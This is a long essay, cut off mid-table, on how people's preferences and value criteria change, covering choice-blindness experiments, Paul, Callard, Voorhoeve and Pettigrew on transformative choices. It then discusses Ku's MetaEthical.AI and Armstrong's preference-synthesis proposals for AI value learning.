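Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden, found a way to change what people believe about their own choices. In experiments they published with colleagues in 2005, participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants usually didn't notice the swap and explained the choice as if they had made it. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

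When Johansson, Hall and their colleagues later let people choose between the same faces again, people became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected but believed they had chosen.

Attractiveness is perhaps a trivial matter on which few people have firm views. Thomas Strandberg, also working with Johansson and Hall, tested political opinions in a 2018 paper. Participants filled in a survey about current issues, and the experimenters secretly moved some of their answers to the other side of the scale. Participants noticed and corrected about half of these changes. When they rated the issues again, both later in the session and a week afterwards, their opinions had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was much larger among people who had also given arguments for the answers they thought were theirs.

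These changes are hard to attribute to standards that people held about taxes or health care. The experimenters chose which way to alter a participant's answer, and the participant's opinion would presumably have moved the other way if they had made the opposite alteration. At most, participants were following a general standard of agreeing with their earlier answers, and they were wrong about what those answers were.

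Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had really chosen their rules, and saw them again next to their gambles. But they too could have revised because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. The Swedish results are also a reason to be cautious about asking people to explain their changes. The meat-eater might fluently explain how her convictions changed her tastes, but her fluency would be weak evidence that they did.

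About half the time, participants in the political study said that the answer they were shown was wrong and changed it back. Many of their opinions were firm enough to resist a false record, at least when they noticed it, so the experiments don't show that all preferences are easy to change.

### Does choosing a thing make people like it more?

Ordinary choices might change preferences without any trickery. In 1956 the American psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then asked for new ratings. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took results like this to show that people come to like what they have chosen. The usual explanation was that people want to feel they chose well.

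In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose the meat-eater likes fish at 7 points out of 10 and beans at 5, but her ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 6. Given a choice between them, she will probably take the fish. When she rates them again, her ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 5. Her choice revealed a difference that was already there, even though it would look as if choosing had pushed the two dishes two points apart.

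In one experiment, some people rated everything twice before choosing. Their ratings still moved apart in the direction of the choice they later made. At least some of the effect that psychologists had reported for half a century must therefore have come from the method.

Later experiments avoided the problem, for example by letting people believe they had made a choice that the researchers had arranged. Some found that choosing changed people's preferences, and others found no effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of such experiments in 2021 and concluded that choosing does change preferences, though the effect is modest.

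If they are right, the meat-eater's liking for lamb grows slightly each time she freely orders it, whatever she wishes she liked. This effect doesn't depend on any criterion, but someone who has a criterion could use it. She could order the beans partly because doing so might help her come to like them.

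## What if the change alters the criterion itself?

At thirty, a meat-eater who objects to killing animals for food orders beans in the hope of coming to like them. She is trying to change her taste to fit a standard that stays the same. Suppose her standard later changes. At forty she takes over a hill farm, and after some years of keeping sheep she decides that what matters is how an animal lives, and no longer objects to killing it for food. She enjoys lamb again and is glad that she does. This is a relapse by the standard she held at thirty, but by her new standard she has corrected a mistake.

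The notation for revision procedures can accommodate this if the criterion carries a date too:

(*P*ₜ₊₁, *C*ₜ₊₁) = *R*(*P*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *E*ₜ).

The formula doesn't explain why the criterion changed. If *C*ₜ governed the change, her old standard must have justified its own replacement. That could happen if she objected to killing only because she thought it was always painful, and then learned that it needn't be. In that case, a deeper standard about pain stayed fixed and only her information changed. The hard cases for a fixed procedure are those in which nothing she held at thirty would have justified what she thinks at fifty.

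### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015), argues that having a first child changes many people in this way, and that they can't assess the change beforehand. Guides for prospective parents tell them to imagine life with and without a child and choose the life they would find better. The procedure for this in decision theory is to list the possible outcomes of each choice, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and take the choice with the higher total. Paul allows rough estimates, but argues that someone who has never had a child can't make even a rough estimate of what it will be like for her.

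Paul compares such a person to Mary, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows everything science can teach about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known whether she would find red joyful or frightening, so she couldn't have put a value on seeing it. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*. Having a child is usually *personally transformative* as well, meaning it radically changes what it is like to be the parent, perhaps by replacing her core preferences.

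Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that this exaggerates people's ignorance, because partial knowledge of an experience is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes their example of a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can say what the experience is like. It seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that a person who looks because everyone enjoys it isn't choosing by what the experience would be like, and that in a decision this personal she has to put her own value on the outcome. Paul may be right, but that doesn't make looking irrational.

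A change that replaces a person's preferences is a bigger problem for the claim that people revise by a rule they hold than her ignorance of what the change will be like. She can follow a procedure and still be surprised by the result. But if becoming a parent replaces the preferences by which she would judge that result, whether she chose well may depend on whether we use her old preferences or her new ones. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the change would be an improvement by your present standards, since they are judging as vampires. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a similar problem for governments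 that steer people's choices and appeal to those people's later approval. People may approve only because the steering changed their values.

### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, thinks people can bring about such changes by their own efforts. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, she first argues that people can't acquire a value by endorsing it. Suppose a woman values only animals' lives, her family and her independence. If she asks whether animals' lives are valuable, she answers as someone who already values them. She can ask whether someone who valued only family and independence ought to value animals too, but the answer doesn't apply to her, because she isn't that person. She can also check whether her values fit together and conclude that she ought to have a different one, but she still won't have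 acquired that value.

She could go on to change herself, as people do when they join a gym to acquire a liking for exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and the meat-eater's two years of learning to cook beans are an example. But the person at the gym already valued health. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show that self-cultivation doesn't explain how someone could give herself a new value. If the new value follows from her old ones, she was already committed to it and has only worked out what she thought. If it doesn't follow from them, she didn't bring it about herself.

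Callard avoids the dilemma by giving authority to the later self. A student might take a music class because she suspects that there is more in classical music than she can hear. She understands part of her reason now, but the rest will be fully clear only to the music lover she hopes to become. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*. The later self provides the standard by which the student's present efforts succeed or fail. This involves no backward causation, because her present desires cause her later self in the ordinary way.

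If Callard is right, a change can be a person's own work without being a governed change. The student's love of music is not an accident like a stomach illness, but no criterion she held at the start could fully justify it, because her standards did not yet include the value she would come to hold.

But the later self's authority doesn't settle which later self to aim for. Someone with an inkling that there is something fine both in butchery and in rescuing animals could become a master butcher or a devoted rescuer, and each would count the path that led to her as the successful one. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, raises a different objection, that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no actual desire to engage in them. Most music students presumably like some of what they hear, and their present tastes may explain more of their progress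 than Callard's account suggests.

Callard also thinks that parenthood is less of a leap than Paul makes it. According to Thomason in *Aspiration*, she points out that people who are considering it fantasise about it, read about it and spend time with children, so the decision is one moment in a longer process. The change on the hill farm might also be gradual. In her first year the meat-eater eats a sheep that died in a fall, which her old standard allows. The next year she accepts killing a ewe that is in pain, and later one that is merely old. Each step could satisfy the standard she held just before it, even though her standard at thirty would have rejected the last one. Governance would then hold at every step. But nobody could work out from her original standard where she would end up without knowing what happened to her each year.

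### An artist who becomes a banker

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve asks how such changes affect attempts to measure how well off people are. He wants a public measure for questions of justice that respects each person's own view of her good. An obvious candidate is how far her life satisfies the preferences she would have after careful, well-informed thought.

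Voorhoeve distinguishes two kinds of preference. *Limited* preferences rank situations while the person's outlook stays the same. *Extended* preferences rank combinations of a situation and an outlook, so they include preferences about what to prefer. He thinks a measure of welfare should use the extended kind, because someone who didn't care which values she had could hardly commit herself to a cause or a friend.

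Changes in limited preferences cause no trouble. Suppose a woman ranks all lives by the pleasure in them and goes from preferring fish to preferring steak. We can compare her dinners before and after by the pleasure they give her, because she held that standard throughout. The difficulty arises when an extended preference changes, such as her ranking of lives by pleasure.

Voorhoeve's example is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker, and would have a banker's values if he did. Voorhoeve scores each life from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst combination of situation and outlook, judged by the person's values at the time, and 1 is the best. The artist gives his present life 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best combination and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's values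 only 0.3, but would give it 1 once he was living it.

One method is to judge each life by the values the person has while living it. The change then raises the artist's welfare from 0.8 to 1, though he objects to it. Helping him stay an artist can therefore count as benefiting him less than helping him become someone easier to please. This comparison also assumes that an artist's best life and a banker's are equally good, because each scale runs from the worst life to the best by one outlook's values. The other method is to judge both lives by the values he has before the change. The change then lowers his welfare to 0.3. But once he has changed, turning him back into an artist would count as a benefit, even though he would see it as a loss.

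Averaging a person's old and new outlooks, weighted by how long he has held each, doesn't help much. Suppose he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for the last ten. The average would imply that evening classes to revive his love of art improve his life, even if he now sees no value in them.

Voorhoeve sets aside changes that result from coercion, damaged thinking or unduly limited circumstances, since these might discredit the person's later view, but the problem remains for other changes. He concludes that no measure based on satisfying preferences can fully respect everyone's own view of their welfare, and proposes a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main projects. The list also includes the conditions that let people keep or develop the values they want. This seems a sensible way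 for a government to compare citizens, but it is less useful to the artist deciding whether to apply to business school.

### Adding up one's selves

Richard Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he considers whether people facing such a choice should defer to their higher-order utilities, numbers representing how much they value having one set of values or another. He rejects this as a complete answer because higher-order utilities often change together with the ones below. A childless man may approve of preferring to stay childless and, once he is a father, approve of preferring fatherhood. Appealing to a third order may only raise the same question of authority one level up. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher order should take priority when two orders conflict,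 since a person can restore coherence by changing either.

His own proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. When there are three selves and no uncertainty about the outcome, the value of an option *a* is

*U*(*a*) = α₁*U*₁(*a*) + α₂*U*₂(*a*) + α₃*U*₃(*a*),

where each *U* is one self's utility and the weights α add up to 1. If there is uncertainty, she uses her present probabilities. Beliefs need no averaging, because her present ones should already take account of whatever her other selves' beliefs can tell her about the world.

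Imagine the meat-eater at forty, before she takes the farm. At twenty she loved meat and dreamed of living in the hills. Now she thinks it wrong to send lambs to slaughter. She knows that the farm would change her mind, and that if she stays in the city she will remain a fairly contented vegetarian. Let the utilities be these:

| | Past self, at 20 | Present self, at 40 | Future self, at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
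| Take the farm | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Stay in the city | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The scores in the last column come from two different future selves, each judging the life that produced her. With weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on her past, present and future selves, the farm scores 0.6 + 0.7 + 1.8 = 3.1 and the city 0.4 + 4.9 + 1.2 = 6.5, so she should stay. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the farm scores 1.2 + 0.2 + 5.4 = 6.8 and the city 0.8 + 1.4 + 3.6 = 5.8, so she should go. If she ignores her past self, the farm wins exactly when her future self gets more than two thirds of the weight.

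The weights are meaningful only if all the selves' values are measured on the same scale, because doubling one self's numbers has the same effect as doubling her weight. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to finding a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul doubts that different selves' values can be compared in this way, and thinks it wrong to treat one's future selves as other people.

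Pettigrew himself raises a further problem. A man is thinking of adopting a girl, Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His tastes will shift as he gathers evidence about her temperament. At one point, for instance, he will think one temperament 75% likely, and will value it at 6 and the other at −10. Being her parent is then worth ¾ × 6 + ¼ × (−10) = 2 to him. It is also worth 2 to him at every other time, and he values not adopting at 1, so adopting seems better. But if he calculates separately for each temperament and each course his evidence might take, giving his selves equal weight, adopting comes out at 0, which is less than not adopting.

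So the rule can recommend the opposite choice when someone describes the same options in more detail. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. That is hard for someone who, if Paul is right, can't foresee what she will come to care about.

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks that rationality rarely dictates the weights, and that the few constraints on them have more to do with morality. He instead offers considerations for choosing them, most of which follow the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Two selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or because one made sacrifices that benefit the other.

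Some philosophers, including Richard Brandt, have held that past desires should count for nothing. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but it would be quite reasonable for her to go because her grandmother wanted it. Pettigrew uses such cases about other people's wishes to argue that a past self's wishes may count too.

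Before weighing a person's past values against their present ones, we have to know whether their values have changed. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who valued facing death without religion but who, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, finds God while standing day after day in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and asks for a priest after a car crash on the way home. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still has his old values and that fear is keeping him from acting on them, whereas Brenda's values have changed. The request for a priest is therefore not enough to tell whether someone has adopted a new criterion or failed to live by the old one.

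If the weights depend on closeness, a future self with a new criterion gets less weight because she shares fewer values with the present one. The meat-eater would then choose something like the first set of weights and stay in the city. Someone who fears being trapped in her present outlook might choose the second. The weights therefore settle much of what a revision criterion was supposed to settle, and they can change as well. At fifty, on the farm, she may think that at forty she gave her future self too little weight. Pettigrew's sum also takes her later utilities as given, so she can use it to choose between changes but not to derive her next values.

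### Trusting the values one arrives at

Perhaps the meat-eater's real criterion is more general and stayed the same through all these changes, such as "trust the values I acquire by honest effort". She could have followed it at thirty, when she taught herself to cook beans, and again on the farm, when she learned to look after sheep.

This standard does rule out tastes that come from a stomach illness, a vampire's bite or a secretly altered survey answer. Suppose, in the earlier example of three dishes and four yearly reviews, that she can reach a new ranking either by honest effort or in some other way. Each year she can keep her ranking or switch to one of the five others in either of these two ways. That makes 11 possibilities a year and 11⁴ = 14,641 histories, of which the standard allows 1,296, or about 9%.

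The 1,296 histories include every possible sequence of rankings, so the standard is less strict than it sounds. It forbids some ways of changing her ranking but doesn't rule out any ranking she might end up with, unlike the rule that lamb may never rise. Trust in honest effort is lawful in a weak sense, because someone who knew how she changed could tell if she broke it. But it is almost no help in predicting what she will value, and two people who both follow it may end up with very different values, perhaps only because their experiences came in a different order.

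Paul's own advice rules out even less. She suggests deciding whether to have a transformative experience by asking whether one wants to discover who one will become. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Callard objects that this gives no way to value one discovery above another. A person who was curious enough could use it to justify becoming a parent, a banker or a vampire.

The meaning of "honest effort" can shift too. A recruit to a sect may believe when she joins that honesty requires listening to critics, and a year later that it requires ignoring them. Her standard would have changed, although she would still describe it in the same words. To prevent this, she would have to fix some details beforehand, for example that she must hear the other side and remain free to leave. But the standard may then become too narrow. Brenda's faith came to her in front of a sculpture, and parents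 don't usually acquire their love for a newborn by effort. People who trust values like these must either have another criterion as well or have no criterion at all.

Even values that a person acquires honestly can be a bad guide to the choice that produces them. In an example of Pettigrew's, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. She also knows that if she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child too much to wish she'd had a different one. Her love would be as genuine as any parent's, but it hardly seems a reason not to wait.

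Another of his characters, Cheragh, has had a novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, the honest effort will raise her literary standards, the finished book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Her choice has no fixed point, because either option will leave her with values by which the other would have been better.

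## Can a person's criteria be defined from a complete model of the brain?

Nobody can judge the meat-eater's changes by her own criteria without knowing what those criteria are. What she eats doesn't reveal them, and she may make up her explanations on the spot. June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, proposes to find them in her brain. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku introduced MetaEthical.AI, an attempt to define in computer code what people would value if they followed their own standards for what to value and how to decide. An AI would then take the result as its goal.

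Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of the adults in it. Ku aims to get the definition right and leave the rest to engineers. Ku calls the project "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run.

### Finding decisions in a brain

The causal model lists the states a brain can be in and what each leads to. It has no labels such as "likes lamb" or "wishes she didn't", so the first task is to translate it into those terms. Ku looks for a *decision algorithm*, a description of how someone's beliefs and preferences produce decisions, and a function that translates brain states into states of that algorithm. Write *T* for the brain's change from one moment to the next, *D* for the algorithm's corresponding step and *f* for the translation. Leaving out what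 reaches her through her senses, every brain state *b* has to satisfy

*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*)).

Suppose *b* is the state of the meat-eater's brain as she reads a menu. We can let the brain run and then translate its final state into a state of the algorithm, or we can translate *b* first and then run the algorithm. Both must give the same decision, such as ordering the beans.

A description that just gave each brain state a new name would pass this test without explaining anything. Ku's later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), adds further requirements. The algorithm should describe the brain's workings much more briefly than a full list of states would. Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and its decisions should serve its goals, including its goals about which goals to have. It should also be "ambitious" and explain as much as possible,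 since a neat account of only the meat-eater's blinking would be of little use. Ku picks the algorithm that best satisfies all these requirements together.

The algorithm's symbols also need meanings. Ku starts with sensations, which refer only to themselves, and defines all other meanings from them using logic and cause and effect. "Lamb" might then mean something like "whatever causes this smell and that taste". When a reader seemed to doubt that beliefs and desires really exist in the world, Ku replied that a physical state counts as a desire when it plays the right role. The algorithm therefore has to match the causes inside the person's head as well as her choices, which makes it more than an account of her behaving as if she had those desires.

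The preference for coherent beliefs and sensible decisions is a form of what philosophers call charity, the principle that if two interpretations fit someone equally well, we should choose the one that makes her more reasonable. The meat-eater's behaviour alone can't exclude the interpretation in which she hates lamb and always acts against her wishes, but charity counts against it. Charity also favours governance. Suppose two algorithms match her brain about equally well. In one, she lost her taste for lamb because she wanted to, and in the other it faded by itself. Ku's requirements will tend to select the first, so finding governance in the selected algorithm would be weaker evidence for governance than it seems.

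The algorithm includes the meat-eater's decisions about what to value and how to decide, as well as what to do. It includes her wish to lose her taste for lamb and her habit of hearing both sides before changing her mind, if that habit really guides her. Ku officially takes no view on what people's higher-order criteria are, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium and prescribe moving one's values closer to it.

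### Simulating the person

Ku first tried to extract a person's criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but gave this up because the brain is too messy. Ku now simulates the whole person instead. On the new definition, a person's rational values are those her decision algorithm would reach if it made "more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". These decisions are about what to value or how to decide, and the optimal ones best satisfy her own higher-order criteria.

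To find these values, the AI simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines the values she has in each. The weight of a continuation depends on three things:

- *Optimality*: how well her decisions about what to value satisfy her higher-order criteria.
- *Agential identity*: how free the continuation is from distortions, which are changes in her values from any other cause.
- *Likelihood*: how probable the continuation is.

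Take the meat-eater at thirty, when she likes lamb but thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. Suppose she also has a weaker wish to share her family's tastes. Here are three of her possible continuations:

1. She decides to give up lamb, learns to cook beans and comes to prefer them.
2. She decides to give up lamb, but before she has done anything about it, a stomach illness puts her off meat.
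3. She moves back near her parents, eats lamb with them every Sunday and stops minding about the killing.

As a simple illustration, we can give each continuation three scores between 0 and 1 and multiply them:

| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight | She ends up preferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to cook | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | vegetables |
| Stomach illness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | vegetables |
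| Sunday lunches | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.021 | lamb |

The two continuations that lead to vegetables have a combined weight of 0.171, against 0.021 for lamb, so vegetables win even though she is more than twice as likely to end up preferring lamb. The illness adds almost nothing to the vegetable total, although it gives her the preference she wanted. Ku uses agential identity to ensure the simulations reveal the person's own dispositions rather than a stranger's, and the illness could have put almost anyone off meat.

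The Sunday lunches get a low identity score on the assumption that she came to like lamb again because she associated it with good company. Perhaps she came to like it because she wanted to share her family's tastes. She would then have followed one of her own criteria at the expense of a stronger one, so the optimality score can stay low. But if the identity score rises to 0.9, the weight becomes 0.189 and lamb wins. The lunches and the preference she ends up with are the same in both versions.

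The likelihood score can also let distorted futures outweigh the others. Suppose that only 1% of her probable futures are nearly free of distortion, with identity scores of 0.9, and the other 99% score 0.1. If all of them are equal in optimality, the distorted futures have eleven times the weight of the others (0.099 against 0.009). The distortions might cancel out if they pushed her in different directions, but they won't if the same advertisements reach her in most of her futures. Distorted futures would need identity scores very close to zero to avoid outweighing the others.

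### One person's bias, another person's taste

In the discussion of Ku's outline, a reader asked how anyone could tell distortions from rational values, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". The reader also thought that distortions account for much of what makes people unique. We normally think of a distortion as a departure from a perfect norm. If that norm is the same for everyone, people without distortions would all be alike.

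Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying higher-order criteria. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to qualify, but they are not part of the definition. So a change isn't a distortion just because an outsider finds it irrational. If the meat-eater wants the company she keeps to shape her tastes, coming to like lamb at her parents' table may satisfy one of her criteria.

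Ku also mostly rejects norms that hold for all agents. Humans probably share many norms because they share an evolutionary history, but Ku expects development and environment to produce subtle differences. Even a shared norm could preserve people's differences if its result depended on each person's present state. For example, "keep any taste that harms nobody" would let one person go on loving beans and another mushrooms.

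This answers the worry about uniqueness well, but to tell whether a change is a distortion, we now have to know which of a person's dispositions are criteria. Suppose the meat-eater tends to drop any opinion that her friends laugh at. She may have a standard of trusting their judgement, or she may just hate being laughed at. The reader asked whether a higher-order criterion could itself be a distortion. Ku said no, even if the person ends up rejecting it, because a rejected criterion is like a reason that other reasons outweigh. We can still ask whether the criterion is rational, but only by appealing to another higher-order criterion, or to the same one if it applies to itself.

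The answer therefore depends on which decision algorithm best satisfies Ku's requirements, which can conflict. Including the meat-eater's sensitivity to laughter as a standard would help the algorithm explain more, but if it also made the algorithm much longer, compression would be a reason to leave it out and treat its effects as distortions. Two programmers who balanced these requirements differently could disagree about whether her sensitivity is a standard or a bias, even if they studied the same brain.

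A complete causal model would still help a great deal. The AI could use it to rerun the two years in which she learned to cook beans, but with her wish reversed, and see whether her taste for lamb still faded. No experimenter can do this with a real person. However, the test requires changing only the wish. If the brain is too messy for Ku to extract a criterion from it, it may also be too messy for anyone to reverse one without changing anything else.

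Economists and philosophers have a related disagreement about theories that define a person's welfare as getting what they would prefer if well informed. Critics object that these theories assume a rational agent inside each person, and that reconstructing this agent's preferences is not feasible. Fumagalli defends the theories against both objections in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025). Ku's assumptions remove most of the practical difficulty, but a complete model of the brain might still show that a person has no single set of criteria.

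### Which changes count

Ku doesn't need every change in a person's values to follow a rule. Hormones, illness and advertising can change them in any way, because the procedure is supposed to give such changes little weight. Setting these changes aside would trivialise a claim about how people actually revise their values, but Ku is defining what people should value by their own standards. Accidental changes wouldn't refute that definition, however many there were, and the definition gives no evidence about how often people's criteria actually change their values. The definition works only if changes governed by a person's criteria can be told apart from distortions.

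In a later discussion, Ku agreed that biases, including those from competition for status, help shape people's moral views, but said the theory avoids these distortions. In Ku's theory, people's conscious desires don't matter much either, unless they are endorsed by the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. The meat-eater's strong liking for lamb could then matter less than a faint wish to be rid of it, the kind of result Franklin and colleagues warned against. Ku could reply that the meat-eater's own criteria may give some weight to strong likings, but if they don't, the theory does little to protect her liking for lamb.

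Ku's definition may also exclude some changes that people value highly but that none of their earlier criteria fully justifies, such as Callard's student coming to love music or a parent coming to love a newborn. If the definition counts these changes as distortions, it gives less weight to the futures in which they happen. A defender could say that the student already had a general criterion, such as trusting tastes she acquires by honest effort. This reply works only if the algorithm that best fits her brain at the start includes such a criterion.

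It is also unclear how agential identity should treat gradual change. Ku introduced agential identity partly because simulated people could become very different from the original person. But the meat-eater might also change a lot through small steps that she approves of by her own standards, as she did on the hill farm. If agential identity depends only on what caused each change, she keeps a high score. If it also depends on how different she has become, an honest change of mind counts for less just because it is large.

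### Combining people's values

At this stage, the AI has a set of rational values for each person, written in that person's own concepts. Before comparing people's values, Ku replaces these concepts with the things they refer to. For example, two fathers may both want "my children" to do well, but they mean different children. Ku then applies a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences, and describes the result as a kind of centre of gravity between them.

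A reader noticed that Ku's rule gave only a ranking of outcomes, which isn't enough for choices that involve risk. Suppose everyone ranks a feast first, an ordinary dinner second and starvation third. An AI can't tell from this ranking whether to provide the ordinary dinner or take a 50% chance of a feast and a 50% chance of starvation. Ku agreed and said that people's rankings would probably have to cover both outcomes and lotteries, in which each outcome has a probability.

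Another objection was that the compromise depends on how one divides up the outcomes. One could measure disagreement by the number of pairs of outcomes that two people rank in opposite orders. If the meat-eater prefers beans to lamb and her brother prefers the reverse, they disagree about one pair. If we list lamb in a blue bowl and lamb in a white bowl as separate outcomes, they disagree about two pairs, though neither cares about the bowls. Their disagreement over lamb would then count for more relative to other disagreements. In the first version, Ku assumes that someone has already settled the list of outcomes, or that the AI takes it from its own model of the world. Ku also uses a social welfare function to combine the continuations of a single person, so both objections apply even when only one person is involved.

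### Could it run?

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory, and published the annotated code. One reader expected to find steps that nobody knows how to compute. Ku knew of only one, the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No general method can calculate it, but Ku thought a finite approximation could be used instead. A reader also pointed to the step that maps each brain to the values of its rational self. Ku answered that the program does this by combining the person's possible continuations.

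The procedure may be computable in principle, but running it is infeasible. If just one yes-or-no event a day could affect the meat-eater's values, she would have 2¹⁸²⁶ possible continuations over five years, or more than 10⁵⁴⁹. Ku described the program's complexity as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential". The procedure also needs a complete causal model of her brain. Ku says a whole-brain emulation, a detailed working copy of a brain in software, would probably be enough, but nobody has made one of a human brain.

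In 2019, about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly for the easier functions and simpler cases. Ku expected to find many more bugs, mostly minor, and noted that the program is hard to test because it is written for an infinitely powerful computer. Such tests can help show that the code does what Ku intended, but not that Ku is right about what a person's values are. Ku later suggested also checking whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program, and hoped that an AI could eventually correct the remaining errors in an adequate theory.

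Ku also described the project as a scaffold and said that anyone who disagreed with one part could replace it with a different philosophical theory. In April 2021 Ku gave a talk about the ideas behind the project and took questions from Stuart Armstrong. As of July 2026, Ku's forum profile listed no later post about the project.

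## Can preferences about preferences be combined into one utility function?

Ku's program would simulate what a person could come to value. In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed working only from what she values now. His research agenda describes how an AI might combine one person's preferences, including her preferences about her own preferences, into a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI would then aim for outcomes with high numbers. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that this route to safe AI would work, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

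### Small judgements in small models

Armstrong had shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, so a designer has to assume something about where preferences are. He assumes they are in people's mental models. When the meat-eater thinks about dinner, she pictures a plate of lamb and a plate of beans, and one looks better. Armstrong calls such a judgement, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect, a *partial preference*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, he gives the example of someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend than alone, a judgement that involves almost nothing else about the world.

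He trusts these models more than words or actions, because people who lie about what they want usually know that their words don't match what they are picturing. He also admits that calling these judgements a person's preferences is the theorist's choice, and that no natural fact requires it. The choice avoids the earlier impossibility result, because two people could behave identically while picturing different things.

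An AI would have to recognise "lamb" in the activity of a brain. Armstrong suggests testing each guess about what a pattern of activity stands for by checking what the pattern predicts. If a researcher thinks a pattern stands for hunger, but it predicts sex and never eating, the guess is wrong. Armstrong considers finding these models in the brain the most important part of the project, although readers mostly argued with him about how to combine the preferences afterwards.

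### Questions short enough to be safe

At any moment, a person has only a few such judgements in mind. Armstrong finds the others with short hypothetical questions, which he calls *one-step hypotheticals*. For example, the AI estimates what the meat-eater would think if a friend asked her about fish, or if she read a news story about slaughterhouses. It treats each question as though it were the first, so that no answer influences another.

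The questions have to be short because long questioning can create the preference it is meant to find. But even a few words can change the answer. In an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines describing liposuction to someone who has never thought about it. She will be against it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by", but won't mind it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". Short questions therefore limit the problem, but the AI still has to deal with the contradictory answers.

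It would give less weight to judgements about very unfamiliar situations, such as what we should do if plants were conscious. Another post of Armstrong's, *Models of preferences in distant situations*, describes someone who says that if he were poor he would save his money, although he would actually spend it. He really has this preference about being poor, but he would lose it if he became poor. The meat-eater at thirty could likewise be confident but wrong about what she would want if she kept sheep.

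### Adding them up

Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover all outcomes. For example, the meat-eater's judgements about particular stews and roasts become a general liking for meat. The AI then rescales the preferences so that the best outcome under each scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. Finally, it weights each preference by how strongly she feels and adds them together.

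As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that there are only two possible dinners, lamb and beans. The meat-eater's liking for meat has a weight of 0.6 and her wish to spare animals has a weight of 0.4. With two outcomes, each preference gives 1 to its favourite and −1 to the other, so the totals are:

- Lamb: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- Beans: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

Lamb ranks above the other dish, but a third dish that tasted like lamb and harmed no animals would rank above both. Armstrong expects such compromises to be common because few preferences are exact opposites. He suggests that even an altruist with murderous tendencies could compromise by doing charity work and playing violent games online.

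The common scale can affect the result more than one might expect. Let the meat-eater rate the taste of lamb at 10 and of beans at 6, and add a bland vegetable stew that she rates at 2:

| Dinner | Score for taste | Score for sparing animals | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
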